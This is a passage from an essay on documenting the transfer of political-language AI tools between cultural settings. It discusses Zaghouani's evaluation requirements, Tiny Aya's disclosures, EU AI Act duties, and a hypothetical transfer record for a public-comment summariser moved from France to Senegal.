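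These records describe what the makers of a dataset or model know about it. Someone who moves a model also needs to know how the old setting compares with the new one, such as whether *démocratie* and *demokaraasi* can share a label. None of the three formats has a section for this comparison.

### Zaghouani's minimum requirements

Zaghouani sets three minimum requirements for studies of political language systems. Researchers should report results separately by language and genre, analyse errors in at least two culturally specific failure modes, and document how people can contest the system's outputs and have mistakes corrected.

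The first requirement should also cover countries, since a developer could report an excellent result for French using only comments from Lyon. Zaghouani also recommends that people who build political test sets record how each setting defines its categories and which categories they deliberately treat as non-equivalent. The minimum should include this record, because results by language rarely reveal concept collapse.

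Zaghouani's evaluation matrix has eight dimensions (nine according to the text), and their importance depends on the use. For summaries of public consultations, Zaghouani prioritizes cultural fidelity, which includes preserving meaning and dissent, and democratic safety, which concerns errors that affect people's participation. Academic comparisons may need more emphasis on ontology alignment and calibration, and commercial moderation may need more on indirect speech and robustness across languages. Evaluators should document why they chose their weighting. Any use above minimal risk should be tested on at least three dimensions, with both quantitative and qualitative methods.

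A weighted average can also hide a weakness. Suppose a tool scores 60 for cultural fidelity and 95 for robustness across languages. Its average is 70.5 if fidelity counts for 70% and 84.5 if fidelity counts for 30%. Evaluators should therefore choose the weights before they see the results. A minimum score on each dimension would be safer, because robustness across languages doesn't help people whose comments the tool distorts.

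### What the makers of Tiny Aya disclose

The product page for Tiny Aya, by Salamanca and colleagues at Cohere, lists 70 languages and recommends each regional variant in a single line. Earth, for instance, is "best for West Asian and African languages". The test on northern Nigeria did not show that Earth also knows more than the other variants about life in Africa, though a reader might infer this from the recommendation.

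The technical report by Salamanca and colleagues is much more informative. They report that they expanded the fine-tuning data by translating it into more languages, and that they used other language models to generate the answers for some datasets. They acknowledge that translated requests keep an English-centred framing and neglect culture. To reduce this problem, they used language models to rewrite some requests with local references. A deployer in Tanzania would learn that some of the model's Swahili training conversations were translated from English, and that a language model added the local details.

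A footnote in the same report mentions that Brazilian and European Portuguese are hard to tell apart. The product page lists Portuguese without this warning, so a Brazilian ministry that read only that page would miss it.

The developer of a general model cannot meet Zaghouani's third requirement alone, however thorough its documentation. Cohere does not know who will download Tiny Aya or what they will use it for, so the organisation that uses the model has to provide a way to contest its outputs.

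### What European law requires

Article 10(4) of the European Union's AI Act comes close to a rule about cultural transfer. It requires the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system to take into account, as far as the system's purpose requires, the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, kept this rule but postponed it. The rule will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and asylum decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

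The amendments also strengthen a duty to disclose information when a system changes hands. If a company turns another company's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell that company about the system's known limitations and failure modes, unless the provider has clearly specified that nobody may make that change.

Developers of general-purpose models, which include large language models, have had separate duties since 2 August 2025. Under Article 53, they must keep technical documentation of how they trained and tested a model, including the test results, and give it to regulators on request. They must also tell companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limitations, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the duties to keep documentation and inform these companies, unless the models pose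 systemic risk. Article 53 does not require separate results for each country or language.

Companies still have little detailed guidance on how to comply with the AI Act. According to the European Parliament research service's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), standards bodies had published only one of the Act's harmonised standards, on quality management. The European Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models and pointed developers to a voluntary code of practice.

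The EU AI Act would probably not require a cultural check for most of the political tasks in this field. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems meant to influence how people vote, but not summaries of consultations or the detection of hate speech. It also applies only to systems that companies supply or put into use in the EU, or whose output people use there. A French tool transferred to Senegal is outside its scope if people use the output only in Senegal.

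### A one-page transfer record

A deployer can put the missing facts on one page. In this hypothetical example, a French ministry has used a tool to summarise public comments on local services, and a ministry in Senegal wants to use it for comments on a rural water plan.

| Entry | Transfer record |
|---|---|
| Components | A language model, a speech transcriber and a language detector, with the version and training languages of each |
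| Source setting | France: written comments in French on local services |
| Target setting | Senegal: written and spoken comments in French and Wolof on a rural water plan |
| Concepts held equivalent | *Commune* as an elected local authority; complaint about a broken pump |
| Concepts not held equivalent | *Démocratie* and *demokaraasi*, which can also mean fair shares; village chief, an office with no French counterpart |
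| Local test results | Comments whose main point the summary kept, as judged by three local readers: written French 184 of 200 (92%), spoken French 87 of 100 (87%), written Wolof 84 of 100 (84%), spoken Wolof 142 of 200 (71%). Standard set in advance: 80% in every group |
| Known errors | Complaints about unfair shares reported as complaints about elections (6 of 60, down from 21 before adjustment); polite criticism reported as approval (14 of 50) |
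| Adjustments made | Separate labels for elections and fair shares; Wolof examples in the prompt; staff read comments on which the tool has low confidence |
| Uses ruled out | Summarising spoken Wolof, which staff do instead; counting support for the plan; identifying commenters; use in other countries |
| Reviewers and their powers | Two members of water users' associations, two linguists and a local councillor, who can stop the tool at any time. One wanted to exclude written Wolof too |
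| How to contest an output | Every statement in a summary links to the comments behind it. Anyone can object in French or Wolof, by phone or at the commune's office. An official from outside the project replies within ten working days and can correct the summary |
| What triggers a new review | A new version of any component; a new topic or language; a change in the law on local government; errors in more than 5% of the statements that staff check; twelve months since the last review |

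The tool kept the main point of 83% of all 600 comments, which is above the standard. A record with only that figure would have hidden the failure on spoken Wolof. People who speak at village meetings in Wolof are probably less likely than other commenters to write to a ministry in French, so the tool would have served them worst. Ruling out this use protects them only if the ministry pays staff to read the transcripts, because otherwise nobody will summarise their comments.

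The list of non-equivalent concepts contains only the differences that somebody noticed. If it is empty, readers can't tell whether the reviewers found nothing or never looked, so the record should state which. Bender and Friedman give similar advice about missing facts in data statements, and suggest giving ranges instead of exact details that could identify annotators. In a country where criticising the government is dangerous, a transfer record should leave out the reviewers' names.

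### Whether documentation changes practice

Some people appear to take notice of documentation, despite the common objection that nobody will read the record. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed 32,000 model cards and found that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. But downloads are a poor measure of a transfer's success, because a useful card may reduce them by persuading a ministry not to use an unsuitable model.

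There is better evidence that the design of a form affects how people fill it in. When Gebru and colleagues tried their questions on product teams at two large technology companies, the teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions grouped in one section. The researchers moved these questions to the relevant stages of the work and reworded others to discourage yes-or-no answers. For the same reason, a transfer record should ask which concepts are not equivalent. If it asks whether someone has checked for equivalence, people can answer "yes" without naming any such concepts.

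Organisations can also make the record a condition of using a system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that no training dataset enter an organisation's registry without a datasheet. This ensures that the datasheet exists, but people may still ignore it. Software can enforce some entries even if nobody reads them. For example, the Senegalese ministry could program its tool to reject spoken comments in Wolof, so that an official who has never seen the record cannot summarise them by mistake.

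A record can also be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a model card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and recommend outside audits and better ways for users to report problems. Their example of a toxicity classifier shows why users' reports matter. Some users found that the first version performed poorly on comments with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version did better.

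The people a system affects are the least likely to see its documentation. *["Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024]* raises this concern about model cards, which may suit practitioners and regulators better.

If that 2024 paper is right, the ministry should not rely on villagers finding the record. In every summary it publishes, it could explain how to object, and it could also announce this in Wolof on local radio.

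### Consultation without control

Another objection is that organisations consult communities to make a system look legitimate and then do what they had already planned. Zaghouani calls this tokenistic consultation and holds that it fails the paper's governance requirements because the community gains no meaningful control. The entry for reviewers therefore has to state their powers, since "We consulted water users' associations" would be true even if the ministry had ignored everything they said.

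The CARE principles for Indigenous data, which Carroll and colleagues set out in 2020, offer a stricter standard. They are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Zaghouani presents them as a complement to the FAIR principles, under which research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The two sets can conflict because a community with authority over its data may decide that outsiders should not reuse it.

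CARE also gives weight to a community's objections, which a datasheet can miss. Gebru and colleagues ask whether individuals consented to the use of their data and whether they can withdraw that consent. But every speaker in a recording might agree to its use while the community as a whole objects, for example because the stories belong to everyone in it. Any objection has to come before training, because withdrawing a recording from a dataset does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

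CARE is harder to apply to a national consultation. Many Indigenous peoples have institutions that can decide on their behalf, but no single body speaks for everyone who comments on a water plan. If the ministry gave village chiefs a veto, they could use it to suppress complaints about themselves. A mixed panel that can stop the tool, along with a right for anyone to contest a summary, is a reasonable substitute, though the ministry still chooses the panel.

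### The burden on small institutions

Bender and Friedman estimate that writing a data statement takes two to three hours once the information is available. Gathering the information for a transfer record takes far longer. If three readers each spend two minutes on each of the 600 comments in the Senegalese test, they need a combined 60 hours. A shorter form would save little of that time, and the ministry needs the test whether or not it documents the transfer.

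Strict requirements can also exclude people. Bender and Friedman imagine a future in which a research association makes standardised data statements compulsory. In this scenario, reviewers reject papers from less established institutions because their statements are incomplete, and other researchers stop creating datasets because it is easier to reuse an old one and copy its statement. They suggest mentoring and a less rigid standard as remedies. The EU similarly allows smaller companies to submit simplified technical documentation for high-risk systems.

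*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) provides full datasheets for three popular datasets but uses a shorter format, the data brief, for the wider collection, because writing full datasheets for every dataset would not scale with limited resources. A small town council could likewise keep a short transfer record that lists the concepts that don't match, the uses ruled out and the way to contest an output. It could borrow the list of concepts from another Senegalese institution, but would still need to check it with local people and run at least a small test on its own comments.

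A language model could draft much of the record, including the component versions and the table of results. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because writing them is meant to make people reflect on their choices. That argument is strongest for the entries on concepts and ruled-out uses, where the ministry needs the judgement of people who know the new setting.
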